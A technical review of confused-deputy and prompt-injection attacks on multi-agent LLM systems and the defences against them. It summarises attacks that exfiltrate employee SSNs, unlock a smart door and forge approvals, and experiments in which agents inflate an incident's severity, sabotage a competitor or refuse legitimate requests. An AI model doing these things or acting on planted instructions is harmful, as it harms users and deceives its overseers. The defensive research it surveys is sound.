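In their example, a logged-in employee asks an assistant to show all employee salaries. The employee has no permission to use the HR database, but the assistant does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the assistant runs the query under its own permission, the employee sees data they could not have opened themselves. A stronger login would not prevent this, since the employee is who they claim to be.

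A privilege group tests whether the agent may access the target, meaning whether (agent, target) is in R. The agent has this access in every confused deputy attack, so the test always passes. The group check does not test whether the requester may access the target, which would distinguish the employee from an HR manager asking the same question.

Siu and colleagues classify the attack as a failure of "source authorization", the requirement that instructions come from authorised sources. Yet their formula for it requires only that the source be authenticated, and the employee is. The query does violate their separate requirement on data flows, under which the source of each argument in a tool call must be allowed to send data to the destination, because the employee may not send anything to the HR database. To apply this requirement, a system has to trace the query back to the employee, and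 Siu and colleagues treat that tracing as an ideal function that real systems can only approximate.

The condition doesn't cover the stranger's invoice, because the user is entitled to spend their own money and the formula doesn't include the stranger, who has no right to spend it. Siu and colleagues would call this indirect prompt injection. Dantuluri and Sundi count it as a confused deputy attack, which they summarise as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The group check fails whichever name is used, but a defence that compares each request with the user's own rights would stop the salary query and let the invoice through.

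*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a system with a defence of that kind. Its database agent could read a private table of employee data only while serving a user with the necessary privilege. An attacker without that privilege could not get the data by asking for it, so the attacker put an instruction in a text field of a public table and waited for a privileged user to ask a harmless question that involved that table. The database agent then fetched the employees' social security numbers and told the coordinating agent to have them emailed, and a notification agent sent them to the attacker.

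The researchers ran each of five models 3,000 times and counted an attack as successful only if the correct data reached the attacker's address. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in every 4 to 9 questions, depending on the database and on how much the attacker knew about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked them once in every 9 to 20 questions, and GPT-4.1 once in every 17 to 56. o4-mini almost never leaked them, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did, though in a variant without email it occasionally copied the private data into the public table. Naik and colleagues calculate that even one leak in 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days.

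### The smart-lock demonstration

Ji and colleagues staged a smart-lock attack that shows the same failure between two agents in AIOS-AutoGen, a version of the AutoGen framework that runs on AIOS. The user installs a web browsing application from a third-party repository, and the application comes with a search agent. This agent has no access to the locks, but its built-in instructions, which the user can't see, make it ask all the agents to unlock the front door whenever the user searches for something. The smart-lock agent then opens the door.

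The attack broke no access rule. The search agent was allowed to send messages, and the smart-lock agent was allowed to use the unlocking tool. If the search agent had called the tool itself, a working access check could have refused the call. A search agent should not ask for the front door to be opened, but nobody had made that expectation a rule.

Ji and colleagues also got an honest search agent to make the request by placing an instruction in the content it retrieved. They reproduced the effect on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT. MetaGPT's agents send messages to particular recipients, so the attack doesn't depend on broadcasting. The demonstrations show that the attack can work on three systems, but they don't include success rates. This isn't enough evidence to call the weakness "pervasive", as Ji and colleagues do.

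### Smaller groups

One could object that the system gave its agents too much access, and for the smart lock this is largely right. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this kind of attack works only if agents can delegate tasks and the receiving agent treats the request as legitimate. A search agent has no need to contact a lock, so the administrator could block messages between them. The attacker would then need a third agent to pass the request on.

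The payments agent is harder to protect because other agents have to tell it what to pay. Suppose k of n agents hold a right and any agent can message any other. Each holder could be a deputy for each agent that lacks the right, which makes k(n − k) possible pairs. With 12 agents, six holders make 36 pairs and a single holder makes 11. The number is zero only if no agent or every agent holds the right. In the first case no agent can pay for the hotel, and in the second the search agent doesn't need a deputy because it can charge the card itself.

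Smaller groups are still worthwhile because they reduce the number of deputies, and narrower rights limit what each deputy can do. If the payments agent can only pay hotels, up to $500 at a time, a stranger's invoice for $5,000 will fail, but a fraudulent hotel charge of $400 will still go through.

Dividing the work more finely can also create new deputies. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which agents with few privileges retrieve information and agents with more privileges act on it. This keeps the card away from the agent that reads web pages, but the agent with the card must then rely on what the reading agent passes on. *Risks and Controls* adds that if agents can start other agents, an agent without a right may be able to start one that has it.

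Taken to its limit, the reply would give each agent only the rights it needs for its current task. Kanchi (*Permitted but Unauthorized*, 2026) considers this unachievable at scale, because organisations grant permissions by role and rarely change them, while assignments change by the hour. That may be too strong, since automatic expiry worked in the CreepScope tests, at least when the needed rights were known in advance.

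Kanchi's experiments suggest that misuse would continue even then. In one simulation, two agents each had a security incident to resolve and competed for the same escalation slot. Blocking every action on the other agent's incident cut avoidable missed deadlines from 14 or 15 in 40 runs to at most one. But an agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident and take the slot. Neither of the two defences Kanchi tested detected the lie, because the agent was allowed to set that value. Nobody had deceived these agents, so they were not confused deputies, but the check had the same difficulty because the agent, the resource and the operation were all permitted.

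The number of rights an agent holds may not be the main influence on whether it misuses them. In another simulation, Kanchi let agents sabotage a competitor's software release and varied how the interface presented the option, while keeping permissions the same. No agent took the action in the 624 runs where the list of suggested actions left it out, although the tool was still available. When competing agents saw the action listed and its payoff stated, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never took it in 100 runs.

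### Frameworks that check the tool but not its arguments

Many agent frameworks control access through capability gating, which means choosing which tools to offer each agent. This has the same weakness as a privilege group, because an agent that may use the payment tool can use it for anyone. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely available products in June 2026 to see whether each one checks the arguments of a tool call before executing it, and refuses the call if the check fails. The products were LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are general frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

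All three had capability gating, but none checked argument values this way by default:

- LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. A developer can add human approval. The standard callbacks can observe a call, but their return values can't block it.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes on the arguments. If the model asks for a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message, and the framework doesn't record a security event.
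- The Stripe toolkit limits which actions an agent may take, and the customer's Stripe key sets further limits. Within them, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer or payment reference the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic could not examine the code on Stripe's own servers, which may check more.

A format check can confirm that an account number is text, but not that the account belongs to the merchant. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this by giving LangChain a prepared model output that requested changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system, while ScopeGate, a check he wrote, refused the same call.

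The missing check matters because models do produce such calls, as his 27-model test showed. The test counted a trial as an attempt if the model issued a forbidden tool call or revealed a planted marker. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for the cheaper models and 0.189 for the flagships, but individual models varied widely. GPT-4o-mini made an attempt in every trial, and GLM-5.2 in 8.7 per cent of trials.

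The wording of the injected text strongly affected how often models attempted the forbidden action. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted it in 2.7 per cent of trials when the text was a plain demand, and in 45.9 per cent when the text presented the action as part of the user's task. Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from zero to 57.1 per cent. A defence tested only against plain demands may look much more effective than it is.

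Mellafe Zuvic is the sole author of the benchmark, the audit and the proposed defence. He acknowledges that the wording comparison used one set of scenarios, one way of delivering the text and single-turn exchanges. He gives no confidence interval for the difference between the averages for cheap and flagship models, and he inferred from prices which models companies are likely to deploy. The audit of the frameworks doesn't depend on any of this, since anyone can inspect the versions of the code he named.

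### How readily agents obey other agents

If the access check can't refuse the deputy, the only remaining safeguard is the deputy's own judgement. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get 18 models available in July 2025 to install a program that gave an attacker control of the computer. Seventeen models did so when the instruction was in the prompt, 15 when it was hidden in a document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models had refused the instruction in at least one of the first two cases.

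That doesn't mean agents always obey each other, because Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded. Also, the receiving agent's only job was to execute the other agent's instructions, so the models may have been following their assigned role rather than trusting a fellow agent.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, separated some of these influences. They gave four small models 30 harmful tasks, three times each. They also reworded each task as routine work, so that a transfer to an attacker became a vendor payment against an invoice. The reworded task went either straight to the model or through a planning agent, whose output arrived as an ordinary message or under a notice that the planner had approved it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the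 model complied:

| Model | Openly harmful, direct | Reworded, direct | Reworded, from planner | Reworded, from planner, "approved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 64.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 35.6 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 56.7 |

Rewording was the most consistent danger. In a larger set of 114 scenarios, it raised compliance by 16 to 24 percentage points for every model except Claude, where it had no effect. The notice of approval made Gemini and DeepSeek more compliant and Claude less compliant. When Liu and colleagues instead told the receiving model to evaluate the task independently, compliance fell sharply.

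The planner protected GPT-4o-mini mainly by refusing. GPT-4o-mini complied in 6.3 per cent of cases when the planner refused, and in 78.6 per cent when the planner turned the task into steps. An intermediate agent can therefore make a harmful request more persuasive. None of the models had real tools, and the model that judged their answers rated compliance 13 to 28 percentage points higher than two other judges did, so the comparisons are more reliable than the individual percentages.

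An agent's status relative to the requester may also affect whether it complies. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents assigned a lower status complied more often with another agent's unsafe requests, though some requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke. Agents also trust bad advice. In *Under the Influence* (2026), a malicious adviser lowered task performance by 40.6 per cent on average, and models that were better at the tasks were not significantly better at resisting the adviser.

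More capable models don't reliably recognise who has authority over a task. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks in simulated everyday apps. In some versions, a person who had not set the task asked for a change, such as a contact who emailed a different password from the one the user had chosen. Such requests made the models fail 42.2 per cent of the tasks they otherwise passed, compared with 9.7 per cent for instructions planted in a record. The strongest group of models failed 55 per cent. The requests came from people, but a message from another agent puts the model in much the same position, because the sender belongs in the system but has no authority to change the task.

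A careful model can also fail when a less careful one relays an attacker's instruction. When Naik and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the coordinating agent and GPT-4.1-mini for the other agents, the system leaked data about once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the attacker's instruction, so Claude Sonnet 4 never received the original wording, which it might have flagged as suspicious.

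Current models do better when nobody is trying to deceive them and the records show whether the requester is entitled to what they ask for. In Zhao and Lin's benchmark, which gives the agent broader access than the requester, GPT 6.2 Astra made a forbidden change or disclosure in 2.0 per cent of the cases where it should have refused, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro did so in 35.9 per cent. But GPT 6.2 Astra also refused or put off 31.8 per cent of legitimate requests, so a company that relied on its judgement would have a fairly safe deputy that often failed to help people entitled to it.

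## Checking the requester's authority as well as the agent's

A group check confirms that the payments agent may charge the card. To refuse the stranger's invoice but still pay the hotel, code outside the model must also check something else about the request, such as who wanted the payment, which account will receive it, or what the agents read before asking for it. Researchers have built checks for each of these.

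### The intersection rule

The simplest of these checks allows an agent acting on someone's behalf to do only what both the agent and that person may do. The system therefore refuses the employee who asks for everyone's salary but answers an HR manager who asks the same question. Siu and colleagues describe the attack as a failure by the agent to act with the user's permissions instead of its own.

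*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule to longer chains. Let K₀ be the rights of the person who started a task, and K₁ to Kₙ the rights of the agents that handled it in turn. The last agent may use only

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ.

The system removes expired rights before it computes K*, and each further agent in the chain can only shrink that set. Some existing systems don't keep the information needed for this calculation. For example, OAuth, a standard that lets one online service use another on a user's behalf, can issue a token that identifies the user but doesn't record the chain. A service may then get more rights than an agent in the middle of the chain had.

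For the four travel agents, the result depends on whose rights the system combines with those of the payments agent:

| Payment | Party counted as the requester | May that party charge the card? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's invoice | Mail agent | no | refuse |
| Hotel bill | Travel agent | no | refuse |
| Hotel bill | User | yes | allow |
| Stranger's invoice | User | yes | allow |

Checking the agents' privileges blocks a hotel payment that the user wanted, because the designer deliberately kept the card away from the travel agent, while checking only the user's privileges allows the stranger's invoice to be paid. The administrator can prevent both errors by creating a narrower privilege, to have the card charged through the payments agent, and giving it to the user and the travel agent but not to the mail agent. This still fails if the travel agent finds the stranger's request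 in a stored history and acts on it, because the recorded chain then doesn't include the mail agent.

The rule gives no protection if the system records the wrong requester. If every call reaches the card service under the payments agent's own name, the service intersects that agent's rights with themselves, which leaves only the ordinary group check.

The rule also doesn't help when injected text triggers actions under an authorised user's name. In the attack by Naik and colleagues, the database agent read the private table only for privileged users, so the attacker waited for one of them to ask a question. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* is right that the rule prevents the classical confused deputy attack, in which the caller has fewer rights than the deputy. Its defence against injection also relies on the injected action needing a right that someone in the chain lacks, but the user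 already has the right to pay an invoice.

Another difficulty is that the intersection rule can block an agent's own bookkeeping. In Hardy's example, the rule would have protected the billing file, since the user had no right to write to it. But it would also have stopped the compiler from collecting statistics, since the user had no right to write to the statistics file either. The payments agent has the same problem when it works for the travel agent and has to record a payment in its own history, where the travel agent may not write. The system therefore has to distinguish an agent's own bookkeeping from work for others. The code around the model has to make this distinction, because a model allowed to make it could classify the stranger's payment as its own bookkeeping.

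*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* uses the rights each party held when it delegated the task, even if that party has since lost them. A right the user withdraws could therefore remain usable until it expires, so delegated rights should have short time limits. Tran-Truong and colleagues' delegation rules avoid this delay.

Ideally, the system would trace each request back to whoever really caused it. The first step is finding which inputs acted as instructions, which Siu and colleagues consider an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Their combined formula for a secure action also makes little use of this information. It accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's task, but a separate condition already requires every action to serve that task, so the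 condition on sources never blocks an action that the other condition would allow. In one of their examples, a recipe website tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment cards to use. They call this a violation, but the purchase serves the task, so only their rule on data flows could block it.

### Capabilities and the argument over access lists

Hardy's remedy was to pass a ticket with the request. When the user approves a hotel, ordinary code could create a ticket for one payment of up to $400 to that hotel. The travel agent passes the ticket to the payments agent, which has no standing right to use the card and must attach a ticket to every charge. If the mail agent forwards the stranger's message, the payments agent can't charge the card, because no ticket came with the message.

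Defenders of access lists can reply that a list may include the user's rights as well as the agent's. A guard that checked both would have refused the salary query and the write to the billing file without tickets. This works if the guard receives the true requester's identity and each request has only one requester. The compiler had two sources of authority, so a guard with a list would have had to determine which one applied to each write. A ticket sent with the request shows which authority applies.

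Tickets can cause the same confusion if a program holds several. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) points out that when possessing a token is enough to use it, nothing ties its use to the request the program is serving. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) accepts that capabilities solve the problem for a single call, but notes that a program carrying out several steps may hold authority from several unrelated sources. The payments agent might hold a ticket for the hotel and, from another task, one for the electricity company. Injected text could cause it to use the wrong one. The paper's solution is to require every right used in later steps to fall within the rights the request began with.

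That is close to the intersection rule, except that the rights are attached to the request instead of looked up by name. Checking an access list for both the requester and the agent is enough in simple cases, but an agent that works for several people or on several tasks needs rights attached to each request, and code rather than the model should choose them.

*AGENTCAP* describes a system that issues such a ticket for each tool call. The agent states the call and its purpose. A policy engine checks, among other things, that the purpose is on a permitted list, that the agent has taken any required earlier steps, and that the new right would not form a forbidden combination with those it already holds. If every check passes, the engine signs the ticket, a short-lived token, and a separate gateway verifies it before forwarding the call. In the sample banking policy, a token to send money lasts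 30 seconds and works once. The model supplies the stated purpose, so it proves little, but a token issued for one purpose can't be used for another.

The system also checks where sensitive arguments came from. For example, the recipient of a payment must appear in a source that the policy author has marked as trusted, such as the user's own request. An account number found only in a stranger's email fails the check.

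Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, who wrote the paper, tested the system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks that plant instructions in the material agents read. The attack success rate here counts completed actions:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without the system | With it | Loss of task success without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
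| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Some of the remaining attacks only required the model to write something, which a check on tools can't prevent. Others used a tool argument that the policy didn't protect, or a source that nobody had labelled. The researchers wrote the policies from the benchmarks' tool descriptions and user tasks, then froze them before testing, but real users will make requests that no policy author has read. They ran each setting only once and tested no attacks that adapted to the defence. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the policies for each task, stopped about as many attacks but completed only 59.6 per cent of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 74.9 per cent under the newer defence.

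An attacker could exploit the trust score to stop legitimate payments. Each agent starts with a score of 0.8, and each refused call multiplies it by 0.7. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal, which lowers the score to 0.56, blocks the agent from sending money. Each normal action then closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap to 1, so the agent needs 79 normal actions before it can pay a bill again.

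### ScopeGate and per-call authorization

Checking the arguments of each call doesn't necessarily require tickets. ScopeGate, the check that Mellafe Zuvic built after finding none in three common frameworks, compares each call with a policy that the operator has written. It has five stages:

1. *Scope.* The policy must list the tool, so a misspelt or newly discovered tool fails.
2. *Authorization.* Each argument that the policy restricts must have a permitted value. For a payment, this could mean an account on a list of verified payees.
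3. *Money ceiling.* The amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a fixed limit.
4. *Idempotency.* If the tool requires it, the call must come with a trusted key that identifies this particular operation, so that the payment service can recognise a repeat.
5. *Default deny.* Only a call that has passed every stage goes ahead, and any error in the check counts as a refusal.

If the hotel's account is on the list and the ceiling is $500, a $400 hotel bill passes whether or not it is genuine. The stranger's invoice fails at the second stage even if the email has completely deceived the agents.

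The operator must write the policy without using any model output, directly or indirectly, and the policy must stay fixed throughout the conversation. Otherwise the injected text that changed the call could also change the policy. This rule works well for a shop that pays the same suppliers every month, but it is awkward for a travel agency. If the search agent finds a new hotel during the conversation, the system can't pay the hotel until the operator has added its account to the policy and a new conversation has begun.

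The printed algorithm leaves other gaps for the operator to fill. It denies unlisted tools by default, but an argument that the policy doesn't mention can take any value. The ceiling applies to each call, so ten payments of $400 would all pass if each had a key. The algorithm also doesn't compare the requester's rights with the agent's. It would stop the salary query only if the operator wrote a different policy for each kind of user.

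Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 calls designed to get past it, using invisible characters, look-alike letters, wrong data types and strange amounts. None got through the final version. An earlier version had let through NaN ("not a number"). Every comparison with NaN is false, including the test of whether it exceeds the limit, so the code accepted it as an amount.

He then had the model GLM-5.2 attack the check 40 times and told it the reason for each refusal. The model produced 29 unauthorised calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, nine malformed calls, and two harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In ten tests with legitimate requests, ScopeGate refused none.

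A result of zero still leaves room for failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 48 trials is (1 − p)⁴⁸. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest rate that the result doesn't rule out at the 95 per cent level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.061.

| Test | Result | 95% upper bound for a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared bypass attempts allowed | 0 of 48 | 6.1% |
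| Adaptive attempts allowed | 0 of 29 | 9.8% |
| Legitimate calls refused | 0 of 10 | 25.9% |

Even these bounds are too optimistic, because none of the tests was a random sample. Mellafe Zuvic chose the 48 calls himself and corrected the program after one of them succeeded. The adaptive attempts depended on one another, and a real attacker would look for the one input that works. ScopeGate is ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same call, so the 48 results are good evidence about those 48 inputs but little evidence about inputs that nobody tried. The third bound matters to anyone who wants to use the system, because a check that refused a quarter of legitimate payments could have passed this test.

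### SEAgent and the flow of information

ScopeGate judges each call separately, so it can miss harm that comes from a sequence of calls. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but not to send email after reading the file. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) checks each request against the session's earlier actions as well as the delegated rights. The check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases, but on AgentDojo the agents' task success fell by 8.6 points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

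*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping a graph of who gave authority to whom and another of where information came from, and checking both at each tool call. The intersection rule uses the authority graph, while SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues built against their own attacks, uses the information graph.

SEAgent first labels each tool, agent and database. A tool has five labels, which record what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how much harm it could do, whether its results are private, and whether anyone has verified them. Agents and databases have fewer. Agents from unknown sources and web search results are both labelled "unfiltered".

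While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of who has passed information to whom. For the stranger's invoice, the path runs from the mailbox tool to the mail agent, then to the payments agent and the card-charging tool. Before each tool call, SEAgent looks for paths that match a policy. The policy against confused deputies and untrusted agents has three lines:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Goal deny` | Refuse the call if the other two lines match. A policy can also allow the call or ask the user. |
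| `Path agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B` | Look for a path from some agent, A, through something else to a tool, B. |
| `Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND (B.sensitivity!="LOW")` | Apply the policy only if A is unverified and B could do more than slight harm. |

In the smart-lock attack, the search agent is A and the unlocking tool is B. The request passes through the smart-lock agent, the path matches, and the door stays locked.

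Ji and colleagues intend the asterisk to cover indirect routes in general, but their printed algorithm compares a three-part pattern only with paths of exactly three nodes. It would miss a request that went through two trusted agents, or one in which the untrusted agent called the tool directly. The policy against injected text also has three parts, with a tool at each end, so the algorithm would miss the invoice's path, which has four nodes. The released software may handle this differently, but anyone who builds on the printed algorithm should test it with paths of several lengths.

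If the path does match, SEAgent refuses to pay the invoice because information from an unverified source has reached a powerful tool. It would also refuse to pay an electricity bill the user had asked it to find in the mailbox, or a hotel the search agent had found on the web. The labels belong to the tools, so they can't distinguish a genuine bill from a fraudulent one. The administrator can change "deny" to "ask", but then the safeguard depends on users reading the prompts.

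#### Clearing the graph after each request

Once the agents finish a user's request, SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' working context. If it kept both, a web search for one request would make a later, unrelated request look suspicious. Clearing only the graph could leave a malicious instruction in an agent's context with no record of its source.

Agents sometimes need earlier results, so SEAgent stores user requests and tool results with their sources. For each new request, a model selects the relevant entries but can't rewrite them, and SEAgent adds their sources back to the graph. This should preserve the label on a web page that an agent read yesterday. But if the agent copied the page into a local file and opens that file today, the text gets the label of the file-reading tool. Labels don't change while the system runs, so if the file tool is marked as trusted, untrusted text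 from the web page would appear trusted too.

#### Default allow and labels from a model

SEAgent allows any action that no policy matches, so the four policies in the paper protect only against the cases they cover. One of them stops an agent from emailing sensitive personal data, but it applies only to the email tool. If the mail agent gives a password to the search agent, which puts it in a web search, none of the four policies applies. SEAgent should therefore run after an access check that denies by default, so that it can only add refusals.

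A user who answers a prompt with "always allow this pattern" creates a policy for that exact path that takes priority over the general ones, so one hurried answer can permanently disable a safeguard there.

Default allow also makes wrong labels dangerous. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 and people independently label the same 80 tools. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for how much harm a tool could do. For example, o1 labelled a tool that opens web pages "low", although it could lead users to phishing sites, while people chose "moderate". Most of the policies don't apply to tools labelled "low". People corrected the labels before the tests, so the results below assume corrected labels.

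#### SEAgent compared with IsolateGPT

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps each tool in a separate compartment with its own model. IsolateGPT also has a central model that plans the task, and it flags calls outside that plan. The first two rows of the table give attack success rates. The other rows give results on 214 tasks from API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tool use, with each task rewritten as a single request.

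| Measure | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text, AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Poisoned database, extended InjecAgent | 50–80% | 43–55% if the planner reads the text, 3–6% if a compartment does | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, one tool | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Correct tool calls, two tools | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Correct tool calls, three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |
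| Harmless tasks flagged | – | 5.3–18.3% | 0–5.1% |
| Average time per task | 10–16 s | 22–64 s | 9–13 s |

SEAgent did better than IsolateGPT, whose planner had no protection against text from a poisoned database. SEAgent wrongly stopped only two tasks, both because the agent had read Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so attackers could exploit that trust.

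These tests ran without SEAgent's memory component. With that component, accuracy on the original API-Bank tasks was 68.3 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for the unprotected agent. The drop was larger on two-tool tasks, from 74.4 to 50.0 per cent, though Ji and colleagues call the overall difference modest. Token use rose by about a third, and one-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8.

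In longer simulated travel and mortgage conversations with several agents, SEAgent used 32 and 39 per cent fewer tokens, respectively, than a system that kept the whole history. It also met slightly more of the goals in the travel tasks and about 11 points more in the mortgage tasks. But the researchers didn't label the tools or enforce any policies in this test, so the savings come from the memory component, and the overhead of the policies in a multi-agent system is unknown. The evidence that SEAgent prevents confused-deputy attacks is also limited, since Ji and colleagues tested that defence only on the smart-lock case.

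### Signed approvals for a single task

In many systems, one agent reviews an action before another carries it out, so the second agent must be able to tell a real approval from a forged one. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* tested signed approvals in September 2026 on a system of four agents. A supervisor, which was ordinary code, passed each task to a researcher that retrieved information, a validator that reviewed the action and an executor that carried it out on a database of email records. The researcher and the validator used Gemma 4 31B.

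The executor required a signed token that could be used only once, for one task and a limited set of resources. It also required permission from a separate policy, which checked the proposed action and the resources it would touch, and ignored the agents' opinions. In their study, Safin, Zisad and colleagues used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and repeated the main tests three times.

They tried two attacks. In the first, which they call memory poisoning, they replaced the validator with a routine that forged an approval without consulting the model. In a stronger version of this attack, the attacker also had the secret key and could sign a valid token. In the second attack, the researcher retrieved a document that falsely said another reviewer had already approved the action.

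The study measures the attack's effect on both the executor and the validator. The unsafe action rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the executor carried out. The judgment bypass rate is the share in which the attack defeated or avoided the validator's review, even if the executor later refused.

| Attack and protection | Unsafe actions executed | Reviews bypassed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
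| Forged approval, no protection | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval, token and policy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| False claim in a document, no protection | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| False claim in a document, token and policy | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The second row shows why both measurements are useful. An operator who looked only at unsafe actions would see a perfect score and might not notice that the reviewer had stopped working. The 100 per cent figure is unsurprising, though, because the researchers had replaced the reviewer.

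The false document never caused an unsafe action, even without protection, so this attack provides no evidence that the token or the policy works. It mainly made the validator too strict, and it blocked 49.1 per cent of the safe tasks. The researchers added another model call to remove claims of prior approval before the validator read the text. This reduced the share of safe tasks blocked to 7.4 per cent, but the validator then approved 4.2 per cent of the unsafe tasks, all of which the executor refused.

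The researchers tested each safeguard separately against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy alone gave the same results as both safeguards together, while the token alone gave the same results as no protection. A signature shows that somebody with the key approved the action, and the attacker had the key. The researchers didn't test the token against an attacker without the key, which is the case a signature is meant for.

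The choice of signature scheme affects how easily an attacker can get the signing key. This system used HMAC, in which the same secret creates and checks a signature, so anyone who breaks into the component that checks tokens can also forge them. The tokens in *AGENTCAP* use Ed25519, which has a private key for signing and a public one for checking, so an attacker would have to break into the component that issues tokens to forge them.

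The policy's perfect score also calls for some caution. In the main tests, the policy used the same labels the researchers used to grade the results. They repeated the tests with a separate handwritten policy, which also prevented every unsafe action, but the same group had written the tasks. More importantly, that policy receives only an action and its resources. If it permits the payments agent to pay invoices, it will also permit the agent to pay the stranger's invoice. A token issued only for summarising the mailbox would not cover that payment, so the token may matter most in the situation the study left out.

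### Which attacks each remedy stops

Experiments support only some of the entries below. The others follow from how each check works, assuming the operator has set it up correctly and SEAgent's patterns match paths of any length.

| Attack | Intersection rule | Per-call authorization (ScopeGate) | Flow tracking (SEAgent) | Signed task token and separate policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks an assistant for salaries that only the assistant may read | Stops it | Only if the policy differs by user | No | Only if the issuer checks the employee's rights |
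| An untrusted search agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the door | Stops it if the search agent counts as the requester | No, if the door's tool and arguments are permitted | Stops it | Stops it if the task's token doesn't cover the door |
| A stranger's invoice reaches the payments agent | No, if only the user counts as the requester | Stops it unless the account is on the list | Stops it, along with genuine bills that arrive by email | Stops it if the task's token doesn't cover payments |
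| A planted ID replaces the right one in an action the user wanted | No | Stops it if the operator listed the right ID beforehand | Stops it if the source is unverified, along with the wanted action | Only if the token names the ID |
| An attacker forges a reviewer's approval | Only if someone in the chain lacks the right | Stops it if the policy excludes the action | Only if the path includes an unverified source | Stops it, but if the attacker has the key, only the policy helps |
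| The mail agent gives a password to the search agent, which sends it to a website | Stops it if every agent in the chain counts | Only if the policy restricts what the search agent may send | Only with an additional policy | Only if the token or policy excludes that search |

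## Recording requests and permission changes in a log that resists alteration

None of the checks in that table stops every attack, so the operator also needs a record of what the agents requested and did. *LLM Agent Operating System* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the AIOS paper, lists access requests, agent activities and changes to the access-control settings as events for an audit log. It doesn't specify what an entry should contain, and the later description of the access manager omits the log.

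### What an entry should contain

An investigator would need at least these fields:

| Field | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Time and entry number | Nobody can put the events in order |
| Requester, as identified by the system | Nobody can tell which agent acted |
| Original requester | A payment for a stranger looks like one for the user |
| Target and operation | A read looks like a write |
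| Arguments, or a hash of them | Nobody can check which account received the money |
| Decision | A refused attempt looks like a successful one |
| Rule applied | A wrong rule looks like a broken check |
| Parent request | Nobody can connect one agent's request to another's |

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program calculates from data. Changing the data almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash.

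Suppose the user asks the travel agent to have the hotel price emailed to a colleague. The travel agent passes the task to the mail agent, which has no right to read the booking record. The access check might write these five entries:

| No. | Time | Requester | Original requester | Operation and target | Arguments | Decision | Rule | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 10:00:02 | Travel agent | User | Send message to mail agent | hash of message | allow | Travel agent may message mail agent | User's request |
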